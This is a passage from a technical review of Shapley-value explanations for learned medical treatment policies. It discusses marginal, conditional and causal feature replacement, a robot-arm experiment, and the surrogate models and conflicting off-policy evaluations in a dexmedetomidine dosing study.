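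The experiments most relevant to medicine use off-policy data, which come from policies other than the one being explained. FastSVERL weights each record by the same ratio of probabilities as importance sampling, but only for the current action. In the small Mastermind game, the weights reduced the error, but the results were still less accurate than with data from the policy itself. In a gridworld, the raw weights made the estimates worse than using no weights, and weighting helped only after the researchers rescaled the weights to add up to 1 in each batch.

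These conditions were favourable because the records came from earlier stages of the same agent's training, and the computer had stored the exact probability of every action. With hospital records, researchers would have to rely on a clinician model instead. Weighting by the current action alone also ignores how all the previous treatments affect a patient's chance of reaching a given state. No weighting can make up for states that are missing from the records.

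Beechey and Şimşek tested FastSVERL only in games and gridworlds, all with discrete states. For continuous inputs such as blood pressure and lactate, they describe estimating how often each state occurs as a key challenge, because stored experience covers the possible combinations only sparsely. They suggest training another model to fill the gaps, and they consider user studies and trials in real systems essential next steps.

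## Correlated measurements and a robot-arm experiment

Measurements from the same patient tend to vary together. Low blood pressure often comes with a raised lactate and a high dose of vasopressor, and the SOFA score is a sum of points for six organ systems. When inputs overlap, their attributions depend heavily on how the software fills in an input that it treats as unknown. The example of the invented vasopressor policy used marginal replacement, which took the missing value from a reference patient regardless of the known value. Beechey and colleagues mostly use conditional replacement, which averages only over states that match the known inputs. Causal replacement also requires assumptions about which measurements affect which others.

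### Three ways to fill in an unknown input

Write *x* for the patient's values, *X* for those of a randomly drawn patient, *S* for the known inputs and *S̄* for the unknown ones. The three versions of *v(S)* are:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \,\big|\, do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

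Suppose the only known input is a high dose of vasopressor and the software needs a blood pressure.

- Marginal replacement takes the pressure from any reference patient, including those who never needed the drug. It answers the question of how the output responds when someone changes the numbers that go into the model.
- Conditional replacement takes the pressure from patients on the same high dose, many of whom have low pressure. It answers how much the dose reveals about what the policy will do.
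- Causal replacement uses the pressure that patients would have if someone gave them this dose, which would be higher, because the drug raises blood pressure. The *do* in the formula, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks an intervention as opposed to an observation. This version answers how the output would change if the dose itself changed and its effects followed, provided the assumed causal relations are right.

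If the inputs are independent, all three versions give the same attributions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula but approximated it with the marginal one by assuming independent inputs. KernelSHAP therefore uses marginal replacement.

In a small example from Janzing and colleagues, two inputs are always equal, with both 0 in half of the patients and both 1 in the other half. The policy's output is simply the value of the first input. For a patient with both inputs at 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP has a difference of 0.5 to divide between the inputs.

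With marginal replacement, revealing the first input raises the output from 0.5 to 1. Revealing the second doesn't change the output, because the first still comes from a random patient. The attributions are therefore 0.5 and 0. With conditional replacement, revealing the second input shows that the first must also be 1. Whichever input is revealed first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives an attribution of 0.25.

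Now take another policy that reads only the second input. It makes the same decision for every real patient, but its marginal attributions are reversed:

| Replacement | Policy reads the first input | Policy reads the second input |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Causal, if the first input determines the second | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
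| Causal, if something else determines both | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |

In the third row, the first input receives credit even when the policy uses only the second, because changing the first would change the second. The second input receives no credit when the policy uses only the first.

In a similar case, the vehicle at the two junctions follows only the arrow on the sign, but conditional replacement gave the distance half of the credit. When Beechey and colleagues instead assumed that the vehicle turns at random without the arrow, the arrow received 0.5 and the distance 0.

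A severity score and its components could produce the same puzzle in a hospital. Suppose two sepsis policies both receive the total SOFA score and the six organ scores. One uses only the total, while the other ignores it and adds up the organ scores. Both recommend the same treatment for any given patient. In a marginal bar chart, the total would receive all the credit for one policy and none for the other, and a clinician might conclude that only one of them takes overall severity into account. In a conditional chart, the total would receive credit for both policies, but the organ scores would also receive credit for the policy that uses only the total.

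Blood pressure and vasopressor dose overlap less, so the effect would be milder. A neural network can recognise an unstable patient from either, and the weight it puts on each may depend partly on chance during training. Two training runs could then produce much the same recommendations but noticeably different marginal plots.

### Patients who could not exist

Marginal replacement also creates composite patients whose values don't fit together. A creatinine of 5 mg/dl, a sign of kidney failure, scores 4 SOFA points by itself. If the software keeps this value but takes a total SOFA score of 2 from a reference patient, the result is arithmetically impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a model whose third input is the product of the first two, so almost any replacement breaks the relation. Other composites are possible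 but very rare, such as a blood pressure well above normal on the maximum dose of vasopressor, because clinicians would usually have reduced the dose long before the pressure rose that high.

The policy still returns a number for such a patient, which goes into the attributions. A policy learned offline has no records of similar patients to correct that number. The same lack of evidence led some learned policies to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, but in a SHAP calculation it can distort the explanation even if the policy is sound for every real patient. Conservative Q-learning probably offers little protection, because it lowers the Q-values of rare treatments in recorded states, and these composites were never recorded.

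Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often such composites make an explanation wrong. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the cases, all the inputs were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five inputs had the five largest attributions. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because mixing readings of 0 with readings of 1 created new outliers that the model responded to. Conditional replacement produced far fewer errors.

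Composites can also hide a dependence. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but the marginal attribution of sex fell to zero. Conditional attributions were similar for both networks, because other inputs still carried information about sex. An audit that used KernelSHAP to check whether a treatment policy depends on ethnicity could miss a dependence in the same way.

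### Moving a lever

Causal replacement is meant to account for the effects of one input on another, and a robot is a good test because engineers know how its parts affect each other. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared it with KernelSHAP on a small robot arm that had learned to turn a lever to a target angle. The start and target angles were random, at most 57 degrees either side of the centre and more than 23 degrees apart. The reward was −1 at every step until the lever was within about 1.4 degrees of the target, and 0 from then on. The arm learned in two simulators before the researchers ran it on the real lever.

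The policy had eight inputs: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, the lever's current angle and the target angle. Its four outputs controlled the movement of the shoulder, elbow and wrist and the opening and closing of the gripper. Remman and colleagues explained these outputs without a surrogate model. They recorded 15 test runs on the real robot, chose three moments to explain, and used the runs without those moments as reference data.

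For causal replacement they used a method from Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, which accepts a partial ordering of the inputs. The assumed order was:

1. the target angle;
2. the three joint angles;
3. the gripper opening and the two distances to the lever;
4. the lever's current angle.

Inputs could affect others in the same group or in later groups. The researchers assumed that no outside factor influenced several inputs at once. They knew parts of the ordering were wrong. The target angle does not affect any other input, but the software required it to have a place in the ordering. The ordering also implied that the joint angles affect the gripper opening, which is not necessarily true.

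The joint angles and the distances to the lever contain much of the same information, since both describe where the arm is. At all three moments, KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, while causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles because they came earlier in the ordering. The difference was clearest while the arm was pulling the lever, when the two distances accounted for more than half of the total KernelSHAP attribution for three of the four outputs.

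While the arm was pushing the lever, KernelSHAP and causal SHAP gave partly similar results. Both gave the gripper opening the smallest attribution for the three joint movements, and both ranked the lever's angle among the most important inputs. At the moment of grasping, however, KernelSHAP gave the lever's angle the most credit, while causal SHAP gave it the least overall. Remman and colleagues found this curious, because grasping the lever requires information about its position. They suggest that causal SHAP had assigned some of the lever's credit to inputs earlier in the ordering.

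The two methods gave the target angle about the same attribution at each of the three moments. Remman and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithm had detected that the angle had no indirect effects, even though it was at the top of the ordering.

They conclude that causal knowledge can lead to explanations that agree better with human intuition. The evidence is thin, because they looked at three moments, did not ask any users, and had no correct attributions for comparison. The grasping result also went against their own intuition. The experiment does show that the choice of replacement can move an input from the top of the ranking to the bottom, even when the policy, moment and reference data stay the same.

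The causal order of inputs is rarely as clear in medicine as it is for a robot. Heskes and colleagues show why it cannot be inferred from the data. They consider a model that uses only the second of two inputs, and compare four causal structures that produce the same correlation between them. Conditional attributions are identical in all four. Causal attributions give the first input credit if it affects the second or if each affects the other, but not if only the second affects the first or if both have a common cause.

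Clinicians set the vasopressor dose according to blood pressure, and the dose in turn changes the pressure. A recorded state from a four-hour interval may not show which change came first. In Heskes and colleagues' example of mutual influence, the causal and conditional attributions are the same, so the extra causal assumptions would add nothing there.

### The dispute over the right replacement

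Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement on causal grounds. They distinguish a patient's real measurements from the numbers entered into a program. The real measurements may affect one another, but changing one number in the program leaves the others unchanged. They argue that varying each number independently is therefore the right way to find out which inputs cause the output. They object to conditional attributions because an input can receive one even if the model never uses it, as in the example with two equal inputs.

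Frye and colleagues reply that marginal replacement is a poor test of the model, because it relies on outputs for cases unlike any in the training data. They think an attribution should reflect how much the model depends on the information in an input, whichever input carries that information into the model. They also prove that as a prediction model approaches perfect accuracy, its conditional attributions come to describe how the inputs relate to the outcome in the data. So for a model that accurately predicts what clinicians did, conditional attributions would show which measurements best predict those actions, including measurements the clinicians never looked at.

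Heskes and colleagues raise a different objection, that marginal replacement counts only an input's direct effect and ignores a root cause that works through other measurements. In their example, a model receives the season and the temperature but uses only the temperature to predict bicycle rentals. Its marginal explanations are the same for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13 °C. The causal attributions differ because 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

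Both sides offer experiments, but how they defined a correct explanation partly determined the results. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined an input's correct attribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal replacement gives exactly this value in a linear model, apart from sampling error, so it was bound to perform better. Frye and colleagues based the correct explanation of an outlier on how they had generated the data, which favours a method that stays close to the data.

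The disagreement can even reverse the sign of a bar. Frye and colleagues describe a synthetic dataset in which one input could stand for severity, another for the intensity of treatment, and the outcome for death. Here is a version with invented numbers. Half of the patients are severely ill. Intensive treatment goes to 80% of them and to 20% of the others. A model predicts these risks of death:

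| | Standard treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Severe illness | 0.70 | 0.60 |

For a severely ill patient on intensive treatment, the prediction is 0.60, against an average of 0.40. The three versions divide the difference as follows:

| Replacement | Severity | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Conditional | +0.16 | +0.04 |
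| Causal, if severity affects treatment | +0.235 | −0.035 |

The marginal value is negative because the model predicts a lower risk with intensive treatment at either level of severity. The conditional value is positive because intensive treatment is a sign of severe illness. A clinician who took the +0.04 to mean that treatment raises the model's predicted risk would have the direction wrong. None of these values shows whether the treatment works.

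Conditional replacement has practical problems too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the choice a "catch-22", because avoiding impossible composites requires a model of how every set of inputs relates to the rest. The result also depends on how many overlapping inputs researchers include. Suppose a policy starts a drug only if lactate is high and blood pressure is low, the two are unrelated, and each condition holds for half of the patients. For a patient with both, each input has a SHAP value of 0.375. If the state also contains a second blood-pressure reading that always matches the first, the policy makes the same decisions, but lactate rises to 0.417 and each pressure reading falls to 0.167.

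Other criticisms in the paper apply whichever replacement researchers use. If a model multiplies unrelated inputs that each average zero, every input receives an equal share of the output, even if one value is far larger than the others. A positive attribution also doesn't mean that a higher value would raise the output. In one example, the output peaks when the input is 1, and a person at that peak has a positive attribution even though any increase in the input would lower the output. The paper recommends methods built for specific uses over a general measure of importance.

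Two later papers claim that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero.

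A policy with two unrelated inputs illustrates the problem. It gives fluid to every patient except those who have both fluid in the lungs and normal blood pressure. If a patient has low pressure and fluid in the lungs, the low pressure alone guarantees the recommendation. But if each condition is present in half of the reference patients, fluid in the lungs still receives a SHAP value of −0.125, because it counts against treatment when the pressure is unknown. That value is misleading as a reason for this recommendation, but it correctly reflects that the policy is less likely to give fluid to patients with fluid in their lungs.

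### Recent answers for treatment policies

For reinforcement learning, Beechey and colleagues (2025) favored conditional replacement. They accept that marginal replacement always gives zero to an unused input, but consider this less useful for neural networks, which tend to use every input to some extent. They argue that the policy's response to a composite has no clear meaning if the composite is not a valid state. Their framework can work with either version, and they stress that users have to understand the assumptions behind the one they choose. Qian and Zhao also adopted conditional replacement, for policies that play two Atari games, in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2026). The argument for causal knowledge also continues, for example in *cc-Shapley: Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context* (2026).

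Conditional replacement should average over the states that patients would reach under the learned policy, but hospital records contain the states they reached under their clinicians. A policy that started vasopressors earlier would leave fewer patients with low blood pressure and no drug, which would change the correlation between pressure and dose. Unless reweighting of the kind that Beechey and Şimşek tried can correct the mismatch, conditional attributions from the records describe how the policy would act in the states that patients reached under their clinicians' treatment.

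Treating overlapping inputs as a single player in the Shapley calculation can reduce the problem. In the example with two equal inputs, the pair receives 0.5 under all three replacements and for both policies. A plot for a sepsis policy could likewise have one bar for the SOFA score and its components together. The bar would not show which component mattered, but with inputs this closely related, separate bars may reflect the replacement method more than the policy.

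## Dexmedetomidine dosing: explaining a model that imitates the policy

Researchers were comparing the inputs behind learned policies with those behind clinicians' decisions before they used SHAP. An early source of the practice is the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy that chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the policy as "clinically interpretable". To find out what its choices depended on, Komorowski and colleagues trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the administration of both drugs, and estimated how much each measurement mattered for the prediction. They concluded that the policy "relied primarily on sensible clinical and biological parameters".

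Random-forest importance usually measures how much an input improves the forest's predictions. It doesn't show whether the input raises or lowers the output, or how much each input contributed to the output for a particular patient. In the AI Clinician, a clustering algorithm first used the 48 recorded variables to sort similar records into groups, and the policy then chose one treatment per group, so two patients in the same group received the same recommendation even if their lactate differed. The forest's ranking therefore reflected both how the measurements determined the group and which treatment the policy chose for that group.

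In *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a policy that decided each day which of 500 drugs a patient should receive. They fitted one forest to the clinicians' prescriptions and another to the policy's recommendations. The two forests shared six of their ten most important inputs: heart rhythm, white-cell count, urine output, platelet count, coma score and age. The other four were weight, creatinine, urea nitrogen and calcium for the clinicians, and haemoglobin, albumin, a clotting time and lactate dehydrogenase for the policy.

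The prescriptions overlapped less than the lists of inputs. On average, 31% of the drugs chosen by either the clinicians or the policy were chosen by both. The clinicians chose about 23 drugs a day and the policy about 27, so roughly 12 were in common.

Guo and colleagues also left the patient's diagnoses out of both forests, although the policy received them. When they trained the policy without diagnoses, its overlap with the clinicians fell from 31% to 22%, so this input clearly mattered. Diagnoses therefore could not appear in either chart, however much the policy used them, and some of their credit probably went to measurements that vary with them.

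### A policy for a sedative

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) made the comparison with SHAP in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*. Delirium is an acute, fluctuating disturbance of attention and awareness, common in intensive care. Dexmedetomidine is a sedative that may help prevent it and affects breathing less than some older sedatives, but it can slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Guidelines do not settle which dose is best. The policy, called AID (Artificial Intelligence model for Delirium prevention), recommends a dose every six hours, in steps of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per hour up to 1.5.

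The researchers trained AID on 2,531 intensive-care admissions in Seoul, which provided 42,863 six-hour intervals, and also tested it on 274 admissions in Salzburg. Its 35 inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, the coma score and other drugs. The reward is −1 when delirium occurs, +1 at the end of a stay without delirium, and 0 otherwise.

Lee and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which trains a neural network to minimise

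$$L = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{given}})\Bigr] + L_{\text{Q-learning}}$$

The last term is the error that ordinary Q-learning minimises. The term in brackets is a penalty that shrinks as the Q-value of the dose the clinicians gave rises relative to the alternatives. With only two possible doses and equal Q-values, the penalty is 0.69. If the Q-value of the recorded dose is 2 higher, the penalty falls to 0.13. The network therefore favours recorded doses unless the rewards for other doses are high enough to outweigh the penalty.

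AID differed from the clinicians mainly by recommending lower doses. For patients who developed delirium, the clinicians' mean dose was 0.236 and AID's was 0.117. For the other patients, the means were 0.153 and 0.090.

The clinicians had thus given more of the drug to the patients who became delirious. Higher doses may have caused harm, or clinicians may have given more sedation to patients who were already becoming agitated. In the second case, high doses would look harmful in the records, and a policy could learn to avoid them for the wrong reason. Lee and colleagues adjusted part of their evaluation for six possible confounders, such as age and mechanical ventilation, and acknowledge that unobserved ones may remain. SHAP can't distinguish the two explanations because it shows how the recommended dose varies with the inputs, not why the policy learned to recommend it.

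### Two charts and two fitted models

For the SHAP analysis, Lee and colleagues used LightGBM, software that builds decision trees in sequence so that each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They trained a clinician model to predict the doses clinicians had given and a surrogate for AID to predict the doses AID recommended. The charts explain these two models.

In both charts, the top inputs were the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, heart rate, body temperature and platelet count. Next came propofol, another sedative, and then the coma score for the clinicians, and bilirubin for AID.

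Some of these are easy to justify. Dexmedetomidine slows the heart, so a prescriber should watch the heart rate, and the liver breaks the drug down, so bilirubin could matter as a marker of liver function. The platelet count is harder to explain, particularly for the clinicians, who would rarely adjust a sedative because of it. It may be a proxy for something else, such as illness severity. It also changes slowly and differs between patients, so a flexible model trained on many intervals from the same admissions could use it to identify individual patients and reproduce their usual doses.

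The clinician model calls for more caution in interpretation than the surrogate. AID always gives the same answer for the same 35 numbers, so a good enough surrogate could imitate it almost perfectly. Clinicians see things that the record omits, such as a patient pulling at a breathing tube, and two of them may choose different doses for the same patient. The model can learn only the average practice that the recorded inputs predict. If restless patients tend to have a fast heart rate, the model may attribute to heart rate a decision that a clinician made by looking at the patient.

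Lee and colleagues fitted two models of the clinicians' policy, a LightGBM model and a much simpler multinomial logistic regression. They used the regression for the importance-sampling evaluation, but the chart labelled as the clinicians' policy describes the LightGBM model. The chart therefore does not show which inputs determined the weights in that evaluation.

### Testing the imitation

Lee and colleagues call the use of LightGBM models "an indirect approach" and advise readers to treat the results as an approximation. The quality of that approximation depends first on how closely the surrogate reproduces AID's doses (its fidelity). In the main article, they report no fidelity figure for the surrogate and no accuracy figure for the clinician model.

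Even a high figure would leave room for error. Take an invented policy that gives a dose of 0.4 only to patients who receive propofol and also have a low coma score. Of 100 records, 45 have both features, 45 have neither, 5 have only propofol and 5 have only the low score. Surrogate A gives 0.4 to everyone on propofol, and surrogate B gives it to everyone with a low coma score. With marginal replacement and all 100 records as the reference, the results are:

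| Model | Records that match the policy | Global importance of propofol | Global importance of the coma score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Surrogate A | 95 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Surrogate B | 95 | 0 | 0.20 |

The two surrogates have the same fidelity and agree on 90 records, but their rankings are opposite and both are wrong about the policy. Training a one-split decision tree could produce either surrogate, depending on a few records.

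Surrogate A's only errors are in the five records with propofol and a normal coma score, and it gets all five wrong. Researchers can find such errors by measuring fidelity separately for patients in whom two usually related inputs disagree. These patients may be few, but theirs are the records that show which of the two inputs a policy uses.

The overall match rate also needs a baseline. If a policy recommended no drug in 80% of intervals, a model that always predicted zero would match it 80% of the time, and every input would have an attribution of zero. The average dose error is a useful second measure, because an error of 0.1 is very different from an error of 1.0. Both measures should be calculated on patients who were not in the surrogate's training data. If the test used other intervals from the training patients, the surrogate could score well by learning patterns specific to those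 patients.

Comparing two charts requires even higher fidelity than reading one. Suppose clinicians and a policy choose the same dose in 85% of intervals, and each fitted model matches its own target in 85%. Each model is then wrong as often as the clinicians and the policy differ, so the models' errors could account for much of the contrast between the charts. Reporting fidelity separately for the intervals in which the policy and the clinicians disagree would help.

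Researchers can test whether the ranking is stable by refitting the surrogate on resampled patients and with other random seeds. If bilirubin came fifth in one run and ninth in the next, its position ahead of propofol would mean little. They can also retrain the policy itself. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* did this for sepsis and found that changing the input features, time-step length, reward or random seed could significantly alter the learned policy.

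The AID study had already produced the networks needed for such a test. Lee and colleagues divided the Seoul admissions into five parts and trained a separate network to test on each part. They then pooled the doses each network recommended for its test patients and used them in later analyses. If these analyses included SHAP, as seems likely, the surrogate imitated five policies at once. Two patients with identical inputs could have different recommended doses because they were in different test sets, which the surrogate's inputs did not identify. A chart for each network would have shown whether bilirubin influenced the recommended dose similarly in all five.

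Explaining AID did not require a surrogate. KernelSHAP could explain its three-layer, 35-input network directly, as it did the robot arm's policy. Researchers could apply it to the difference in Q-value between the recommended dose and the dose the clinicians gave, which would address the disagreement directly. This would avoid the surrogate's errors, though composite patients would remain a problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that future work explain the reinforcement-learning model directly. The clinicians' decisions do not come from a network, so explaining them will always require a fitted model.

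### Groups defined by what happened later

Lee and colleagues also compared four groups of admissions. For each admission, they averaged the gap between AID's dose and the clinicians' dose, and called the admission "matched" if the average fell below the first quantile, apparently the lowest quarter. They then split the matched and unmatched admissions by whether delirium had occurred, and trained new LightGBM models and drew a SHAP chart for each group.

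In the unmatched group with delirium, the important inputs included C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) and blood pH. In the unmatched group without delirium, the prominent inputs were the fraction of oxygen, systolic blood pressure and carbon dioxide. Lee and colleagues interpret the first result as a sign that AID detected inflammation and metabolic disturbance, and the second as a sign that it failed to detect them. They also suggest that in the groups with delirium, AID may give too much weight to breathing and temperature as predictors of delirium.

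These readings credit AID with distinctions it could not make, because it applies the same rule in all four groups and has no information at the time of a decision about whether the patient will later become delirious. The LightGBM models predicted doses, so a high rank for temperature shows only that temperature helped predict the dose, not that AID or anyone else treated it as a predictor of delirium.

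The charts could differ for other reasons. The groups contain different patients, and so presumably different reference patients, which alone can change a ranking. Some groups are also small. About a third of all admissions involved delirium, so if the proportion was similar among the matched admissions, the matched group with delirium had only about 200 admissions.

Selecting patients by a later outcome can even create an association between a patient characteristic and the dose clinicians gave where none existed. Suppose half of 100 patients have inflammation, and clinicians give a high dose to half of the patients with inflammation and half of those without. If either inflammation or a high dose leads to delirium, 75 patients become delirious. All 25 delirious patients without inflammation had a high dose, compared with 25 of the 50 with inflammation. A clinician model fitted to the delirious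 patients would find that inflammation predicts a lower dose, although inflammation did not affect the dosing.

The matched groups were defined by AID and the clinicians recommending nearly the same doses, so charts for the two would tend to look alike whatever the reasons for those doses. These groups may also contain many patients who needed less sedation to begin with and for whom both chose little or no drug.

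Lee and colleagues could have avoided some of these problems by using one surrogate and one set of reference patients for the whole cohort, calculating each attribution once, and averaging the results within groups. Differences between the charts would then reflect only differences between the patients. Clinicians would also find it easier to use groups defined by information available before the decision, such as whether a patient is surgical or medical.

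### Combined inputs and the propofol inference

In another analysis, Lee and colleagues applied SHAP to principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the original inputs, ordered by how much of the variation in the data each captures. They kept enough components to cover 90% of the variation, then looked up which inputs had the largest weights (called loadings) in the components that ranked highest in the SHAP analysis.

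For AID, the top component mainly represented norepinephrine and dopamine, which support blood pressure. The second represented the sedative midazolam and the painkiller morphine, and the third represented respiratory rate and body temperature. For the clinicians, the midazolam and morphine component came first.

Norepinephrine and dopamine were not among the inputs that Lee and colleagues singled out in the original chart, so a reader who wanted to know what AID "primarily" considers would get a different answer from each analysis. The two analyses don't necessarily contradict each other. If norepinephrine and dopamine each had a global importance of 0.03 and heart rate had 0.05, heart rate would rank first among single inputs, but a component that combined the two drugs could reach 0.06.

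Using components instead of the original inputs removes correlations, which makes SHAP less likely to create impossible patients, although uncorrelated components can still depend on each other in other ways. Components are harder to interpret than the original inputs because each one contains some of every input, and a large loading shows only that the input contributes to the component. Lee and colleagues highlight the twentieth component, which by construction captures less of the variation than any of the 19 before it. Such a component may depend heavily on the particular patients in the sample, so its grouping of norepinephrine with dopamine would need checking in another hospital.

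Propofol led to the most specific clinical claim. According to Lee and colleagues, the SHAP analysis revealed that patients who received both sedatives "required higher dexmedetomidine doses" than those on dexmedetomidine alone. They offer three possible reasons:

- The patients on both drugs were more severely ill or harder to sedate.
- Propofol altered the way the body handles or responds to dexmedetomidine.
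- A higher dose of dexmedetomidine was necessary to counteract the fall in blood pressure from propofol.

The third reason is hard to reconcile with the article's warning that dexmedetomidine can lower blood pressure. The first seems the most likely, since a clinician who can't settle a patient with one sedative will often add another and increase both. But a positive attribution for propofol in a clinician model shows only that the model predicts higher doses when propofol is present. A table of the recorded doses with and without propofol would have shown almost as much.

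To find out whether the patients *required* the higher dose, researchers would have to estimate what would have happened on a lower one, by comparing outcomes at different doses among patients who were equally hard to sedate. A clinician who took the claim at face value might treat a description of past practice as a rule and raise the dose of dexmedetomidine because a patient is on propofol.

### Two evaluations that disagree

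Lee and colleagues evaluated AID with two methods. Fitted Q-evaluation learns Q-values for a fixed policy π by moving them repeatedly towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q\bigl(s', \pi(s')\bigr)$$

This is the Q-learning target, except that the next treatment is the one π would choose and not the one with the highest value. The method uses every record and always returns an estimate, but for doses that clinicians rarely gave in a similar state, the estimate is an extrapolation. Weighted importance sampling instead reweights the recorded returns towards AID's choices. The estimated returns were:

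| | Clinicians | AID | Random doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.051 | 0.390 | 0.137 |
| Seoul, weighted importance sampling | 0.283 | −0.475 | −0.111 |
| Salzburg, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.436 | 0.186 | −0.539 |
| Salzburg, weighted importance sampling | −0.251 | 0.923 | −0.226 |

In Seoul, AID scores clearly better than the clinicians by fitted Q-evaluation and worse by importance sampling. The clinicians' scores can be used to check both methods because their patients' outcomes are known. When a policy is evaluated on its own records, all the weights are 1, so importance sampling gives the average recorded return. The clinicians' importance-sampling score of 0.283 should therefore be close to what happened, which fits the fact that 68% of the admissions were free of delirium. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the clinicians −0.051. Replacing that score with 0.283 would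 remove most of AID's lead of 0.44.

The results for the five test sets support the same conclusion. The clinicians' estimated return was between 0.270 and 0.292 in all five with importance sampling, but ranged from −0.570 to 0.436 with fitted Q-evaluation. In the test set where fitted Q-evaluation gave 0.436, it also rated the clinicians marginally better than AID. The confidence intervals for single test sets were only about 0.1 wide, so they evidently left out most of this variation.

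Random dosing also scored higher than the clinicians in the pooled Seoul data under fitted Q-evaluation. The pooled value of 0.137 is odd because it is higher than the values for all five test sets. *Position* (2024), which reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, also found that random baselines sometimes beat reinforcement-learning policies, depending on the evaluation method and the reward. In the coronary study, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone had the lowest estimated mortality per hospital day of all the policies tested, although it recommended an average of 230 drugs a day.

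Importance sampling is no more reliable here. The effective sample size in Seoul was 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. To calculate the weights, Lee and colleagues gave AID's recommended dose a probability of 0.99 and split the remaining 0.01 among the other doses. A single dose that differed from AID's recommendation could therefore divide an admission's weight by several hundred. The average admission had 17 intervals, so very few admissions kept a substantial weight.

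The resulting estimates were erratic. No patient's return can exceed 1, but in one test set the estimate for AID was 1.086, and in another its confidence interval extended to 5.343. AID scored higher than the clinicians in four of the five sets, but the pooled result was negative, probably because a few heavily weighted admissions in the fifth outweighed the rest. The estimates are too unreliable to conclude that AID causes delirium (from −0.475) or prevents it (from 0.390).

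In Salzburg both methods favoured AID, but the effective sample size was 8.00, three inputs were missing, and the researchers could identify delirium only from the drugs used to treat it. Lee and colleagues list the external validation as a strength of the study, but they also write that the effective sample sizes are "too small to evaluate our policy with reasonable certainty".

They recommend further evaluation with larger datasets. Two studies suggest that larger datasets alone may not be enough. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) included a learned Q-value policy for sepsis in its comparisons.

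| Data | Patients or admissions | Effective sample size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID, Seoul | 2,531 | 3.33 | 0.13% |
| AID, Salzburg | 274 | 8.00 | 2.92% |
| Stroke registry | 44,894 | about 94 | 0.21% |
| Sepsis, Q-value policy | 500 | 1.0 | 0.2% |

In the sepsis study, one patient had nearly all the weight. The stroke registry was almost 18 times as large as the Seoul cohort, but its effective sample size was nearly as low as a share of its total, so the study ruled out importance sampling. If Seoul's share stayed the same as the cohort grew, an effective sample size of 100 would take about 76,000 admissions. A policy closer to the clinicians' practice would need fewer admissions, as would one that spread its probability over several similar doses.

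The stroke study used fitted Q-evaluation instead and found a small improvement over the clinicians, 0.0069, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. It discussed whether even this reflected a benefit of treatment or confounding built into the reward. Estimates taken directly from the learned Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large.

SHAP cannot show which of AID's evaluations is right, and its charts would look equally plausible for a harmful policy. A policy that recommended 1.5 minus AID's dose, for example, would give the maximum wherever AID gives nothing. Every attribution for the dose would keep its size and change its sign. The bar chart of global importance would be identical, with oxygen, heart rate, temperature and platelets still at the top. A beeswarm plot would be reversed, but a clinician would need evidence about patients' outcomes to know which policy to prefer.

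## Ventilation and sepsis dosing: inputs that record earlier treatment

The inputs to a treatment policy usually include a record of recent treatment, such as the current dose of a drug. Because clinicians tend to continue a treatment from one interval to the next, such an input can predict their next decision very well without being the reason for it. This matters for the SHAP charts of AIVE (Artificial Intelligence model for Ventilation control during Emergence), a policy for patients waking from general anaesthesia.

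### Ventilating patients as they wake

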